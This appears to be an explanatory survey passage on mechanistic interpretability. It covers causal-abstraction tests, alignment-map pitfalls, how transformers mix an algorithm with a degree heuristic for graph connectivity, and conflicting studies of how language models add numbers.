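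A second experiment used logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)". There are 64 of them, because X and Y can each be true or false, "not" is optional in three places, and the connective is either "and" or "or". At layer 10 and λ = 1, single causal models covered half the inputs or fewer. A model that stores X after any negation covered 75% when combined with either a model that stores X or one that stores the first inner "not", and another combination covered 88%. At λ = 0.8, each model alone covered all 64 inputs.

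These percentages are less impressive when compared with what an idle part of the network would achieve. In the causal model that stores X, swapping the value of X between any two of the 32 inputs where X is true changes nothing, so the model predicts the original answer. Replacing the contents of an idle part also leaves the network's answer unchanged, so the two always match, which gives 50% coverage at λ = 1. A second idle part, paired with the model that stores X after any negation, can cover half of the remaining inputs in the same way, for a total of 75%. The rise from 50% to 75% is therefore not evidence that the network contains either variable.

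The other results are somewhat better evidence. Idle parts could reach at most 75% for the combination that scored 88%. For the model that stores X, the network achieved an IIA of 80%, while an idle part would have about 75% over all pairs of the 64 inputs. The arithmetic task is a much stricter test because its answers take many values. In that task, an idle part would cover only the 10% of inputs that share one value of X.

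Whether a network uses one procedure or several thus depends on λ. A threshold below 1 can be the better choice. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a network that follows a simple algorithm except on one pair of inputs. A longer algorithm that includes the exception fits the network exactly, but the simple one may explain more, for instance because it makes better predictions. The simple algorithm also lets us describe the network's behavior on that pair as a mistake, while under the longer algorithm it is correct.

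### Comparing circuits without a causal model

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) measures consistency across inputs without proposing any algorithm. Sun divides a task into subtasks, such as adding a three-digit number and a five-digit number, and treats the network as a graph of connected components. For each subtask, he estimates how much worse the network would do without each connection. He calls the resulting list of numbers, one for each connection, a soft circuit.

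Two subtasks have similar circuits if the same connections matter most in both. Sun ranks the connections by importance for each subtask and measures similarity by the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated. A network's circuit stability is the average correlation between two subtasks drawn at random, in proportion to how often their inputs occur in the task. The measure therefore depends on the input distribution, and differences between rare subtasks hardly affect it. If the task can be divided in several ways, Sun uses the division with the lowest average.

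He applied this to Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 79,000 such connections, on sums of two numbers with one to eight digits each, which gives 64 subtasks. When he grouped subtasks whose circuits had a correlation of at least α, the number of groups depended heavily on α. At α = 0.4 there was one group, and at 0.6 there were about five. As α approached 1, each subtask became its own group. So α has much the same effect as λ does for causal models.

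The groups are related to how the model behaves. Sums with a longer first number fell into a different group from sums with a longer second number, although the order doesn't change the answer. Gemma's accuracy also differed between the two orders, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. This is a correlation in one model, and Sun says only that the connection may be causal.

High stability is not always desirable. Another model, phi-1.5, used different circuits for logical expressions with and without brackets. When the only operator is "not", brackets never change the answer, yet the model's performance fell by 40% when Sun added them. In expressions that also contain "and", brackets can change the answer, so a good procedure may well treat expressions with and without them differently. Phi-1.5 also used different circuits for these expressions, and its performance was much steadier.

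Soft circuits show where a network does a calculation but not which algorithm it uses, so if a network runs the same algorithm in two places, Sun's measure counts two circuits. He regards this as an advantage, because a network without duplicate machinery is simpler and theory predicts that simpler solutions generalize better. But it is a drawback for deciding whether a network has one procedure. A high correlation can cause the opposite error, making separate procedures look like one, if it mostly reflects connections that every sum needs, such as those that read the digits.

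### Partitions fitted to the results

Dividing inputs among causal models can be abused in the same way as drawing a domain around a network's successes. The greedy method assigns an input to whichever causal model already works on it, then reports how well that model works on the inputs assigned to it. Pîslar and colleagues do not test the groups on swaps that they left out when forming them. They illustrate their idea with groups that have simple descriptions, such as sums in which X is at most 3, but the method produces only lists of inputs, which can't be used to tell which causal model will apply to a new input.

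The reported faithfulness also leaves out swaps between inputs in different groups. In the invented example, the perfect score at λ = 1 therefore uses only four of the ten pairs. With two groups of equal size, this excludes about half of all pairs, and with ten it excludes about nine in ten. An investigator with enough causal models could divide the inputs into many small groups and reach full strength with very little evidence for any of the models.

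An investigator could partly remedy this by forming the groups from a random half of the pairs and calculating the IIA from the other half. A stricter test, as with a suspicious domain, would be to describe each group and try the causal models on new inputs that fit the description.

Some empty explanations can still count toward the strength even when the trivial model is excluded. An investigator could assign a causal model with a real intermediate step to a few inputs where that step makes no difference. The idle parts in the logic task score well in this way. Testing mainly pairs for which the causal model predicts a changed answer helps, because an intervention that has no effect will fail on all of them.

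### Alignment maps that fit almost any algorithm

Before swapping anything, researchers have to choose an alignment map, a function that reads a causal model's variables from the network's state. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows more complex maps. Sun and Toneva note that many maps can link the same two causal models, and *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable.

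Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any invertible map may be used to relate a network's states to an algorithm's, then any algorithm for a task is a perfect abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that no two inputs produce the same state in any layer, that every possible output can be reached from some state in each layer, and that the network has enough room to match the algorithm's steps. Each state then contains all the information about its input. A sufficiently complicated map can in effect use this information to look up the answer that the algorithm would give after a swap, and then put the network into a state that produces it. A perfect match can therefore reflect computation done by the map rather than by the network.

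The experiments show that training can find such maps. In one, language models are given sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible map, Sutter and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialized models. They also aligned the algorithm with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task. So a high IIA with such a map does not show that a model has learned the algorithm.

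More restricted maps gave more sensible results. For a model with 410 million parameters, the IIA of a rotation roughly followed the model's accuracy during training. An eight-layer non-linear map scored close to 100% throughout, even before the model began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The two kinds of map also gave different results for where a small network compares pairs of shapes. With rotations, the evidence for the comparisons weakened in the third layer, but with non-linear maps the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer.

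One reply is that a useful map should work on inputs it wasn't trained on. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map's IIA was low. This is a good reason to require such tests, but passing one may mean little if the new inputs closely resemble the old ones. For example, the map for the untrained models passed a test on new sentences that contained names from the training data.

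Another reply is to allow only linear maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on the class of maps allowed. They point out that a rotation is enough to find the shape-comparison algorithm, and that as of 2025 no pretrained large language model was known to represent a causal variable non-linearly. But researchers have found non-linear representations in smaller networks. If large models have them too, a search limited to rotations will miss them and underestimate coverage.

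*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a linear map can mislead, by joining two unrelated directions in a network's state. The state differs along one direction between two kinds of input, and moving the state along the other direction changes the output. If the map treats the two directions as a single variable, swapping that variable carries the difference between the inputs into the direction that controls the output. The network then behaves as if it used the first direction to set the second, even if it never does.

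They demonstrated this with an absurd rule of grammar, in which a sentence about a man takes a singular verb and a sentence about a woman takes a plural one. No competent model of English follows it. Yet they found a variable in the language model Pythia-1B that appeared to follow the rule, using a slight extension of a rotation that also stretches or skews two of the new coordinates.

The same extended map found a carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B, where rotations had failed. Swapping the variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 changes the answer from 91 to 81, as the column method predicts. But the original states for sums with and without a carry lay in a region where the map's variable had no effect on the answer, and the direction that separated them was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues deleted both directions, accuracy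 fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The map could also make the "carry" change the answer by amounts other than 10. An algorithm with such a carry would get sums wrong, yet it fit well to a network that gets them right, which is strong evidence that the map was creating the connection.

Before counting the inputs that a causal model explains, researchers can run the same search as a control, either with an algorithm that the network cannot be using or on an untrained network. Only the amount by which the proposed algorithm outperforms the control is evidence for it. In Sasaki and colleagues' study of quantity comparisons, for example, the better causal model's small lead over its rival is more informative than its large lead over chance.

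### Predicting which answers will be right

A mechanism that produces a network's answers should help predict when those answers will be wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five tasks. The mechanisms are well understood for two of the tasks, completing sentences with the right name and judging whether a price lies in a given range. For the other three, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice questions and following instructions, they had only partial causal models.

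Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, first uses inputs that the network gets right to find the part of the network that holds a causal variable. For a new input, they record the state of that part and substitute it into the network's runs on several of the old inputs, one at a time. If the outputs change as the causal model predicts, the network has probably computed the variable properly, and they predict that its answer to the new input is right. The method doesn't require the correct answers for the new inputs.

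They compared this with the model's confidence in its own answer and with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict correctness from internal states. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The simpler methods were competitive on inputs like those used to set up the methods. For multiple-choice questions, confidence scored 0.810 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.785.

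The differences were larger after the input distribution changed. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy. The table gives five of the ten, with the better of two ways of measuring confidence.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy, before and after | Confidence | Probe on the last word of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
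| Choosing a name, different language | 98%, 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, different worked examples | 90%, 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice, added distraction | 65%, 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following instructions, longer prompt | 97%, 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten cases and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. Scores also depended on which internal state was used. When the language of the names changed, a probe scored 0.806 on the state that held the causal variable but 0.607 on the state at the last word of the prompt.

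These results give mechanistic coverage a practical meaning, since the model tends to be wrong on the inputs where the mechanism fails. They do not show that a high IIA on familiar inputs guarantees success on new ones. The method has to run the network on each new input, so it cannot predict accuracy on a distribution that nobody has sampled. The score also measures only how well a method ranks answers, not how many of them are right.

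IIA is also an imperfect guide to how well a variable predicts whether the network will answer correctly. Huang and colleagues found that, on familiar inputs, variables with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but this relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some states in early layers had a high IIA but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the network computes them properly whether or not its final answer is correct. A causal model can therefore be right about an early step on nearly every input and still reveal little about where the later steps fail. Huang and colleagues suggest that when two candidate locations for a variable have similar IIAs, researchers should prefer the one that better predicts errors. This would also help guard against overly flexible maps, since there is no obvious reason they would predict a network's mistakes.

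We don't yet know whether any of this works on harder tasks. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) set up a competition to find out for olympiad mathematics. Entrants are given a problem that a model has solved and must use the model's internal states and behaviour to predict whether it would also solve most altered versions of that problem. In early trials on a model with 8 billion parameters, a probe was right 58% of the time and a method based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither method uses a causal model, but the organizers are writing a short program for each problem that computes the answer step by step, and the intermediate values in these programs are natural candidates for a causal model's variables.

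## Graph connectivity: a network that mixes an algorithm with a heuristic

Interchange interventions compare a network with a procedure that researchers proposed in advance. For graph connectivity, the weights of a small network separate into a part that runs an algorithm and a part that applies a heuristic, so researchers can measure how much of each the network has learned. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) worked this out for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, in *When Do Transformers Learn Heuristics for Graph Connectivity?*, which they revised in 2026 as *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*.

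A graph is a set of nodes with links between some of them. Two nodes are connected if a path of links, of any length, joins them. The network receives a table with a row and a column for each node, with a 1 wherever two nodes share a link and a 0 elsewhere. It must produce a table of the same size that shows which pairs are connected. Ye and colleagues mostly use exact match accuracy, which counts a graph as correct only if every entry in the output table is right.

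### Counting walks and counting links

The algorithm is matrix powering. Let *A* be the input table, with 1s on the diagonal so that each node counts as linked to itself. The entry of *A*ᵏ in row *i* and column *j* is then the number of walks of *k* steps from *i* to *j*, where a step may also stay put. Take four nodes in a chain, 1–2–3–4. The row for node 1 changes as follows:

| Walks from node 1 | To node 1 | To node 2 | To node 3 | To node 4 |
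|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* (one step) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *A*² (two steps) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| *A*³ (three steps) | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Node 4 is three links away, so its entry becomes positive at the third power. If no route led there, the entry would stay at zero at every power. To detect every connected pair, the power must be at least the graph's diameter, which is the greatest distance between any two connected nodes, counted in links along the shortest route. This chain has a diameter of 3.

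The heuristic uses only each node's degree, which is the number of links it has, including one to itself. In a random graph, nodes with many links usually belong to the same large cluster, so a rule that predicts a connection when both degrees are high is often right. But two nodes can become disconnected without either degree changing. In a chain of four nodes numbered in order, nodes 1 and 4 are connected and each has a degree of 2. Removing the link between nodes 2 and 3 disconnects nodes 1 and 4 but leaves their degrees the same, so a rule that uses only those two degrees can't be right about both graphs.

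Whether a shortcut is exact or only a heuristic depends on the graphs it is used on. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) considers grids with one-way links, where comparing the coordinates of two nodes is enough to determine whether a route leads from one to the other. A rule that compares coordinates is therefore always correct on these grids, even though it never follows a link.

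### How far the algorithm reaches

Ye and colleagues prove their results for a simplified transformer in which each layer appends its output to its input instead of adding the two. Each layer multiplies three copies of its input. Two determine the attention weights between nodes, and the third supplies the information that the nodes collect. A layer that receives *A*ᵐ can therefore produce *A*²ᵐ × *A*ᵐ = *A*³ᵐ. Starting from *A*, one layer can produce *A*³, two layers *A*⁹ and three layers *A*²⁷, so a network with *L* layers can be right on every graph with a diameter of up to 3^*L*.

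If the graphs have at least (7/3) × 3^*L* + 2 nodes, no choice of nonnegative weights can do better, because the network will fail on some graph of diameter 3^*L* + 1. The proof has two cases. If a layer gives a positive score to two unconnected nodes on some graph, one can keep the few nodes responsible for this error and arrange the rest in a chain longer than 3^*L*, and the network will still make the error. If no layer ever does this, each layer can at most triple the distance that information travels, so the network misses the connection between the ends of a chain of 3^*L* + 1 links.

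Trained networks had the same limit, even though their weights could be negative. Simplified transformers were at least 99% accurate on pairs of nodes up to 9 links apart with two layers and up to 27 with three, and were unreliable beyond those distances. A standard transformer with two layers was also reliable only up to 9 links.

So even a two-layer network that doesn't use the degree heuristic at all has a general algorithm only for graphs of diameter up to 9. Graphs with 20 nodes can have diameters of up to 19, and over all such graphs the network's matrix powering is a heuristic by Sasaki and colleagues' definition. A third layer would make it general for all graphs of up to 28 nodes.

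Some limit of this kind probably applies to every transformer with a fixed number of layers. *Lost in Tokenization* (2026) argues that such a network can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, whereas connectivity is among the hardest problems in the class L. Computer scientists widely believe that L contains problems outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. The limit applies to networks that answer in a single pass. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, show that two layers are enough for a complete search if the network writes down each node it visits and backtracks at dead ends. Extra layers let such a network look further ahead before each move, by 1 + 2^(*k*−3) links for *k* layers when *k* is at least 3.

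### Two channels in the weights

The numbering of the nodes is arbitrary, so a network should treat them all alike. Its weights can then depend on whether two pieces of information concern the same node, but not on which nodes they concern. Each block of weights therefore has one value along the diagonal and another everywhere else, so it can be written as *aI* + *bJ*, where *I* has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and *J* has 1s everywhere. In a one-layer network for graphs with 8 nodes, this reduces 256 weights to eight numbers. Ye and colleagues trained such a network without imposing this form, and its weights came close to it.

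To see what the two parts do, consider the block of weights that compares the rows of *A* with one another. The attention between nodes *i* and *j* is

*a* × (*A*²)ᵢⱼ + *b* × *d*ᵢ*d*ⱼ,

where *d*ᵢ is the degree of node *i*. The first term counts two-step walks, and multiplying by *A* afterwards extends its reach to three steps. This is the algorithmic channel. The second term is the product of the two degrees, which is positive for every pair of nodes in every graph, whether or not they are connected. In deeper networks, this heuristic channel also uses the number of longer walks that start at each node, but it never checks where they lead.

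To measure the mixture, Ye and colleagues find the matrix of this form that is closest to the trained weights *W*. They then calculate each channel's energy share, which for the algorithmic channel is

⟨*W*, algorithmic part⟩ / ⟨*W*, *W*⟩,

where ⟨ , ⟩ means multiplying two matrices entry by entry and adding up the results. The two shares add up to 1 if the weights fit the form exactly.

### What training strengthens

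In a one-layer network trained on random 8-node graphs, the algorithmic and heuristic channels both grew for about the first 200 of 10,000 steps. After that, the algorithmic share kept rising while the heuristic share shrank.

The proof explains this with the effect of the heuristic channel on the loss. Let *D*ᵢⱼ be how much the score for a pair rises when the heuristic channel gets slightly stronger, and let φᵢⱼ be the probability that the network gives to the pair being connected. The loss then changes in proportion to the average, over training graphs, of

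Σ *D*ᵢⱼ (unconnected pairs) − Σ *D*ᵢⱼ(1 − φᵢⱼ)/φᵢⱼ (connected pairs).

Training weakens the channel when this quantity is positive and strengthens it when it is negative. At the start, φ is low for all connected pairs, so the second sum is large and the heuristic grows. Once the network recognizes the easy connections, φ is close to 1 for those pairs and they add little to the second sum. The false connections in the first sum then weaken the heuristic.

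Pairs beyond the network's capacity upset this balance. The algorithmic channel gives them a score of zero no matter how long training lasts, so only the heuristic can raise φ. If φ is 0.01, the factor (1 − φ)/φ is 99, and one missed connection counts as much as 99 false ones with the same *D*. If the whole graph is connected, there are no false connections to offset the missed ones. Connected graphs beyond capacity therefore always strengthen the heuristic, while disconnected graphs within capacity weaken it once the network has learned the easy connections.

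This result is hard to apply to the main experiment, which used random graphs with 20 nodes and a link between each pair with probability 0.08. Such a graph has on average about four nodes with no links, so hardly any of the graphs are connected. Counting the possible shortest routes of ten links also shows that fewer than one in five can have a diameter above 9. Most of the training graphs beyond capacity must have contained both missed connections and opportunities for false ones, and the theorem does not determine which has the larger effect. The large factor for missed connections makes it plausible that a minority of graphs could decide the outcome, but that factor comes from the loss function chosen for the proof. With the more common logistic loss, a missed connection and a false one push with at most equal force.

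### Changing the training graphs

The main experiment used a standard two-layer transformer, which saw a billion of these 20-node graphs once each. There are more than 10⁵⁷ possible graphs of that size, so it could not have memorized them. Its exact match accuracy was almost perfect on new random graphs, but close to zero on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains or two separate ten-node groups with every pair of nodes in a group linked. More layers and different training settings did not help.

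The degree heuristic can explain these failures. Every node has a twin in the other half of the graph with the same degree and the same number of walks of each length. A rule based on these numbers must give the same answer for a node and its neighbour as for the node and its neighbour's twin, and one of those answers is wrong. Capacity cannot explain the failures, because the greatest distance is 9 in the chains and 1 in the fully linked groups.

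Ye and colleagues then trained the same kind of network only on random graphs with a diameter of at most 9. This network learned to solve the two chains and did better on the fully linked groups. The result is the best evidence for their explanation, since only the training graphs changed and the architecture stayed the same. It also shows that the first network did not fail for lack of layers.

More detailed experiments on this effect used one-layer networks, whose capacity is 3. Removing all training graphs with a diameter above 3 raised the energy share of the algorithmic channel to nearly 100%. Removing those with a diameter of 3 as well did harm. Networks trained on diameters of at most 2 could solve two chains of length 2 but not two chains of length 3. Networks whose training graphs included diameters of 4 struggled with both. The best training set therefore includes graphs with diameters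 up to the network's capacity and none above it.

The restricted network can still have the higher error on some input distributions. A far pair in a random graph is connected by definition, but a network that relies only on the algorithm will miss the connection, while one that also uses some of the heuristic may get it right.

### Gradual mixtures and sudden failures

Ye and colleagues varied the proportion of training graphs that were beyond the networks' capacity, which produced one-layer networks with different mixtures of the algorithm and the heuristic. Networks solved the two-chain graphs perfectly once the algorithmic share passed roughly 90%, even though some of the heuristic remained. A small number of graphs beyond capacity in the training data did no harm.

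A simplified calculation shows how a little of the heuristic can be harmless and slightly more can be fatal. Suppose a network gives each pair of nodes the score

(1 − *b*) × (number of three-step walks) + *b* × (product of degrees),

and reports a connection if the score is above 0.5. In the graph with two separate pairs, unconnected nodes have no walks between them and a degree product of 4, so their score is 4*b*. At *b* = 0.12 this is 0.48, and the whole graph is right. At *b* = 0.13 it is 0.52, and all four unconnected pairs are wrong at once. Exact match accuracy on this graph drops from 100% to zero, although the mixture has barely changed.

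At *b* = 0.12, the network is right on every possible graph with four nodes, so it meets the definition of a general algorithm for that domain, even though 12% of its score comes from degrees. On two separate triangles, however, the degree product is 9 and the score for unconnected nodes is 1.08, so the network reports that all six nodes are connected. The point at which a mixture fails therefore depends on the test graphs and the cutoff. The 90% figure is probably not universal either, because energy share measures the size of the weights, and the same weights have a much larger effect on graphs with high degrees.

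Some of the sharpness also comes from the way of scoring. Ye and colleagues found that the share of individual pairs a network got right rose roughly in a straight line with its algorithmic share. A graph with 8 nodes has 28 pairs. If errors were independent, raising the accuracy on each pair from 90% to 99% would raise the chance of getting the whole graph right from 5% to 75%. (Whether sharp switches amount to a difference in kind is a separate question.)

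A later study describes the whole mixture with one number. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, analyse a network that applies the same layer repeatedly, so that one can run it for more loops after training. After *t* loops its internal state is

*E* + γ^((3^*t* − 1)/2) × (*P*^(3^*t*) − *E*).

Here *P* spreads information from each node to its neighbours, much as *A* does, and *E* is a uniform matrix that treats all nodes as equally related. If γ is 1, the network computes pure powers of *P*. When some training graphs need more loops than the network has, training makes γ slightly smaller than 1, because blending in some of *E* reduces the average error.

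The effect compounds with each loop. If γ is 0.999, the factor multiplying the graph's own structure is 0.99 after three loops, 0.69 after six and 0.04 after eight. Yang and colleagues trained a network with three loops on chains of 4 nodes and tested it on two separate chains of 16. It was exactly right with six loops, but missed connections with fewer and reported false ones with more. The weights were the same throughout, so predicting whether the network succeeds requires knowing how long it runs and on which graphs, as well as the exact mixture.

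### How far the lesson extends

The proofs about training start from weights that already have the two-channel form and are never negative. They show that the heuristic disappears if the penalty for false connections outweighs the reward for true ones at the end of training. Ye and colleagues assume this condition rather than deriving it from the proportion of graphs within capacity. In the experiments, networks trained without these assumptions behaved much as predicted, which makes the assumptions less worrying.

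Energy shares have been measured only in one-layer networks on graphs with 8 nodes. The standard transformer fails where a degree rule would fail, and it improves when the training data are changed in line with the theory, but nobody has separated its weights into two channels, so the evidence that it relies on degrees is indirect. The clean separation also depends on every node playing the same role in the task. Words and digits don't all play the same role, so there is no reason to expect a language model's weights to divide as neatly.

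The remedy, training only on problems within a network's capacity, is just as hard to apply to other tasks, because it requires knowing that capacity and measuring the difficulty of each example. The diameter provides both for connectivity, but there is no known equivalent for most things people ask of language models.

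## When tests of the same network disagree

Ye and colleagues could read the mixture of algorithm and heuristic from the weights of a small network. Nobody can yet do this for a language model, so researchers rely on partial tests, which sometimes disagree. Addition is the best-known case. In October 2024 one group concluded that language models add with a bag of heuristics, and in February 2025 another concluded that they add with an algorithm. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with closely related versions of Llama 3.

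If generality is a matter of degree, some of this conflict should disappear when both sides use the same inputs and the same tolerance for error. The networks are mostly small, date from 2021 to 2024, and answered without writing out any working. The studies are useful for comparing tests, but they do not measure how well current systems do arithmetic.

### Heuristic neurons

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave four models bare addition, subtraction, multiplication and division prompts, such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300. The researchers wanted to find out how the models get answers right, so they analysed only prompts that a model had answered correctly.

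The researchers swapped internal states between problems, one part of the network at a time, and found that a few attention heads in Llama3-8B copy the numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign. The MLPs, layers of neurons that process each position separately, then produce the answer. When the researchers left this circuit unchanged and set every other part to its average state, the circuit scored 0.96 for faithfulness, their measure of how much of the model's performance survives. In the later MLPs, 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough for a high score.

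Most of these neurons respond to a recognizable pattern. One fires for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the answer has a particular digit in a particular place. A neuron counted as implementing a heuristic if the heuristic predicted at least 60% of the problems that most activated the neuron. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation implement at least one heuristic.

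Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it applies to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and by less on other problems. In a second experiment, the researchers chose neurons separately for each problem, based on which heuristics applied to it. Removing 25 of these neurons per layer brought Pythia-6.9B's accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. They conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorization.

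The removal experiments are better evidence than the faithfulness score because they count right answers. The faithfulness score can be high even when the model answers incorrectly. It starts from the ratio of the correct answer's score to the highest score of any answer. If the correct answer scores 24 and a wrong one scores 25, the ratio is 0.96, yet the model gives the wrong answer. The published figure also adjusts for the ratio that remains when every part is in its average state, but this does not remove the problem.

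The account also explains errors poorly. Nikankin and colleagues expected the model to fail on problems to which too few heuristics applied, but more heuristic neurons applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right. The neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was only slightly weaker on the problems the model got wrong.

### Numbers on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, with a short instruction before each sum. They propose that the models represent a number *a* by nine quantities: *a* itself, and

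cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each pair is a position on a circle that repeats every *T* numbers. The circle for *T* = 10 records the last digit, and the one for *T* = 2 records whether the number is even. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles. On the circle for *T* = 10, 7 is at 252° and 8 is at 288°. Their sum is 540°, which is the same position as 180°. This is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. Small networks learn this method, called the Clock, for modular addition.

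To test whether GPT-J uses these circles, they fitted the nine quantities to its internal state at the first number of one sum. They then substituted the fitted state while the model worked on another sum, and measured how much this raised the score of the first sum's answer. In the best layer, substituting the real state raised the score by 8.34. The fitted state raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much, while a polynomial with as many terms raised it by only 3.09. Because a flexible description needs a control, they also tried a fit to the same numbers in shuffled order, which had no such effect.

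The account is less complete at the level of individual neurons. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to get 80% of the sums right when the rest were held at their averages. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of these neurons with combinations of waves, the model kept roughly 75% of that performance. They also could not find the step that combines the two angles. In Llama3.1-8B, the circles for the answer explained less of the model's behaviour, and they think this model probably uses a modified algorithm. They allow that the Clock may be "one method of an ensemble".

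### Evidence that joins the two accounts

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025, Transformer Circuits Thread) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway computes an approximate sum, near 92. Another computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, it described the column method, including the carry.

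Each pathway alone is a heuristic, but together the two can make an exact procedure. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so if the estimate is always within 4 of the true sum, the last digit determines the answer. Two partial cues also combine into an exact rule in the quantity comparisons that Sasaki and colleagues studied. Similarly, the circles for *T* = 2, 5 and 10 together determine the last digit, and the larger circle gives the approximate size. An earlier paper, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found a similar division between slow waves for size and fast waves for remainders.

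The best evidence on how the two accounts fit together comes from Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to add numbers from 1 to 100 and to answer questions such as which month is six months after August. For the August question, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than applying the Clock method directly on a circle of twelve months. When the researchers copied the relevant internal state from this question into the model while it worked on an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14.

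Swapping internal states located the addition in the MLP of layer 18. Of the roughly 14,000 neurons there, 28 write most strongly to the part of the state that holds the sum. Removing these 28 cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in that MLP instead cut it only to 86%. Most of that smaller loss came from sums of two large numbers, so the 28 probably don't include some neurons that track large numbers.

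These neurons fit both descriptions. Each fires at regular intervals, and they fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. One neuron with a period of 5 multiplies two inputs. In the question about hours, one input responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other when the number of hours to add has a remainder of 1 when divided by five. Nikankin and colleagues would call that a heuristic, and they list a very similar neuron in layer 17 of Llama3-8B. Together, the neurons in a group move the state towards the correct point on a circle, as Kantamneni and Tegmark's account requires.

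This suggests that the model builds its circular addition from the heuristics. It does not yet fully reconcile the results, because Feucht and colleagues studied only one layer of one model and numbers up to 100.

### A procedure for comparing tests

An investigator who finds two tests in conflict can proceed as follows:

1. For each test, write down the network, the prompt, the domain X, the distribution D and the error tolerance ε, along with any other cutoff.
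2. Write down the rival hypothesis that the test could have favoured.
3. Write down what the test measures. Behaviour is which answers the network gives. Causal role is whether changing a part changes the answer as predicted. Necessity is whether the network fails without the part, and sufficiency is whether it succeeds with little else.
4. Restrict both tests to the inputs they share, reweight the results to a common distribution, and apply the same tolerance. Rerun a test if it gave no weight to some of the inputs.
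5. Look for a prediction on which the two accounts still differ, and test it.

Štefánik and colleagues include part of the first step in their competition. They judge a model's solution robust only with respect to a stated set of changes to the problem. The table applies the first three steps to the four studies of arithmetic.

| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark | *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* | Feucht and colleagues |
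|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | Llama3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Domain | 0 to 300, four operations, bare prompt | 0 to 99, mainly addition, prompt with instruction | 0 to 99 for plots of features; one sum for the causal graph | 1 to 100; also months, weekdays and hours |
| Distribution | Samples of correctly answered problems; weights not stated | All pairs for accuracy; correctly answered sums for swaps | All pairs for the plots | All pairs for accuracy |
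| Error tolerance | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Rival tested | Removal of unrelated heuristic neurons | Polynomial and other fits | None | Rotation on a circle of months, weekdays or hours |
| Measures | Behaviour, necessity, sufficiency | Behaviour, causal role, necessity, sufficiency | Causal role on single prompts | Behaviour, causal role, necessity, sufficiency |
| Left unexplained | 9% of top neurons; most errors | About 25% of the neurons' performance; how angles combine | Not stated | 9 points of accuracy; how sums become months |

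None of the four studies sets a limit on how many mistakes a model can make and still count as adding. They do use other cutoffs, such as the 60% overlap for labelling a neuron, but they use these to choose which parts of the network to study. The addition section of Anthropic's paper also doesn't report overall accuracy or the share of sums that the two pathways explain.

The row for rival hypotheses has a more serious gap. Nikankin and colleagues did not specify and test a general algorithm, so their evidence against one is indirect. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not test a bag of heuristics. Each paper supports its own account with experiments that could not have favoured the other's.

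### Conflicts that matching removes

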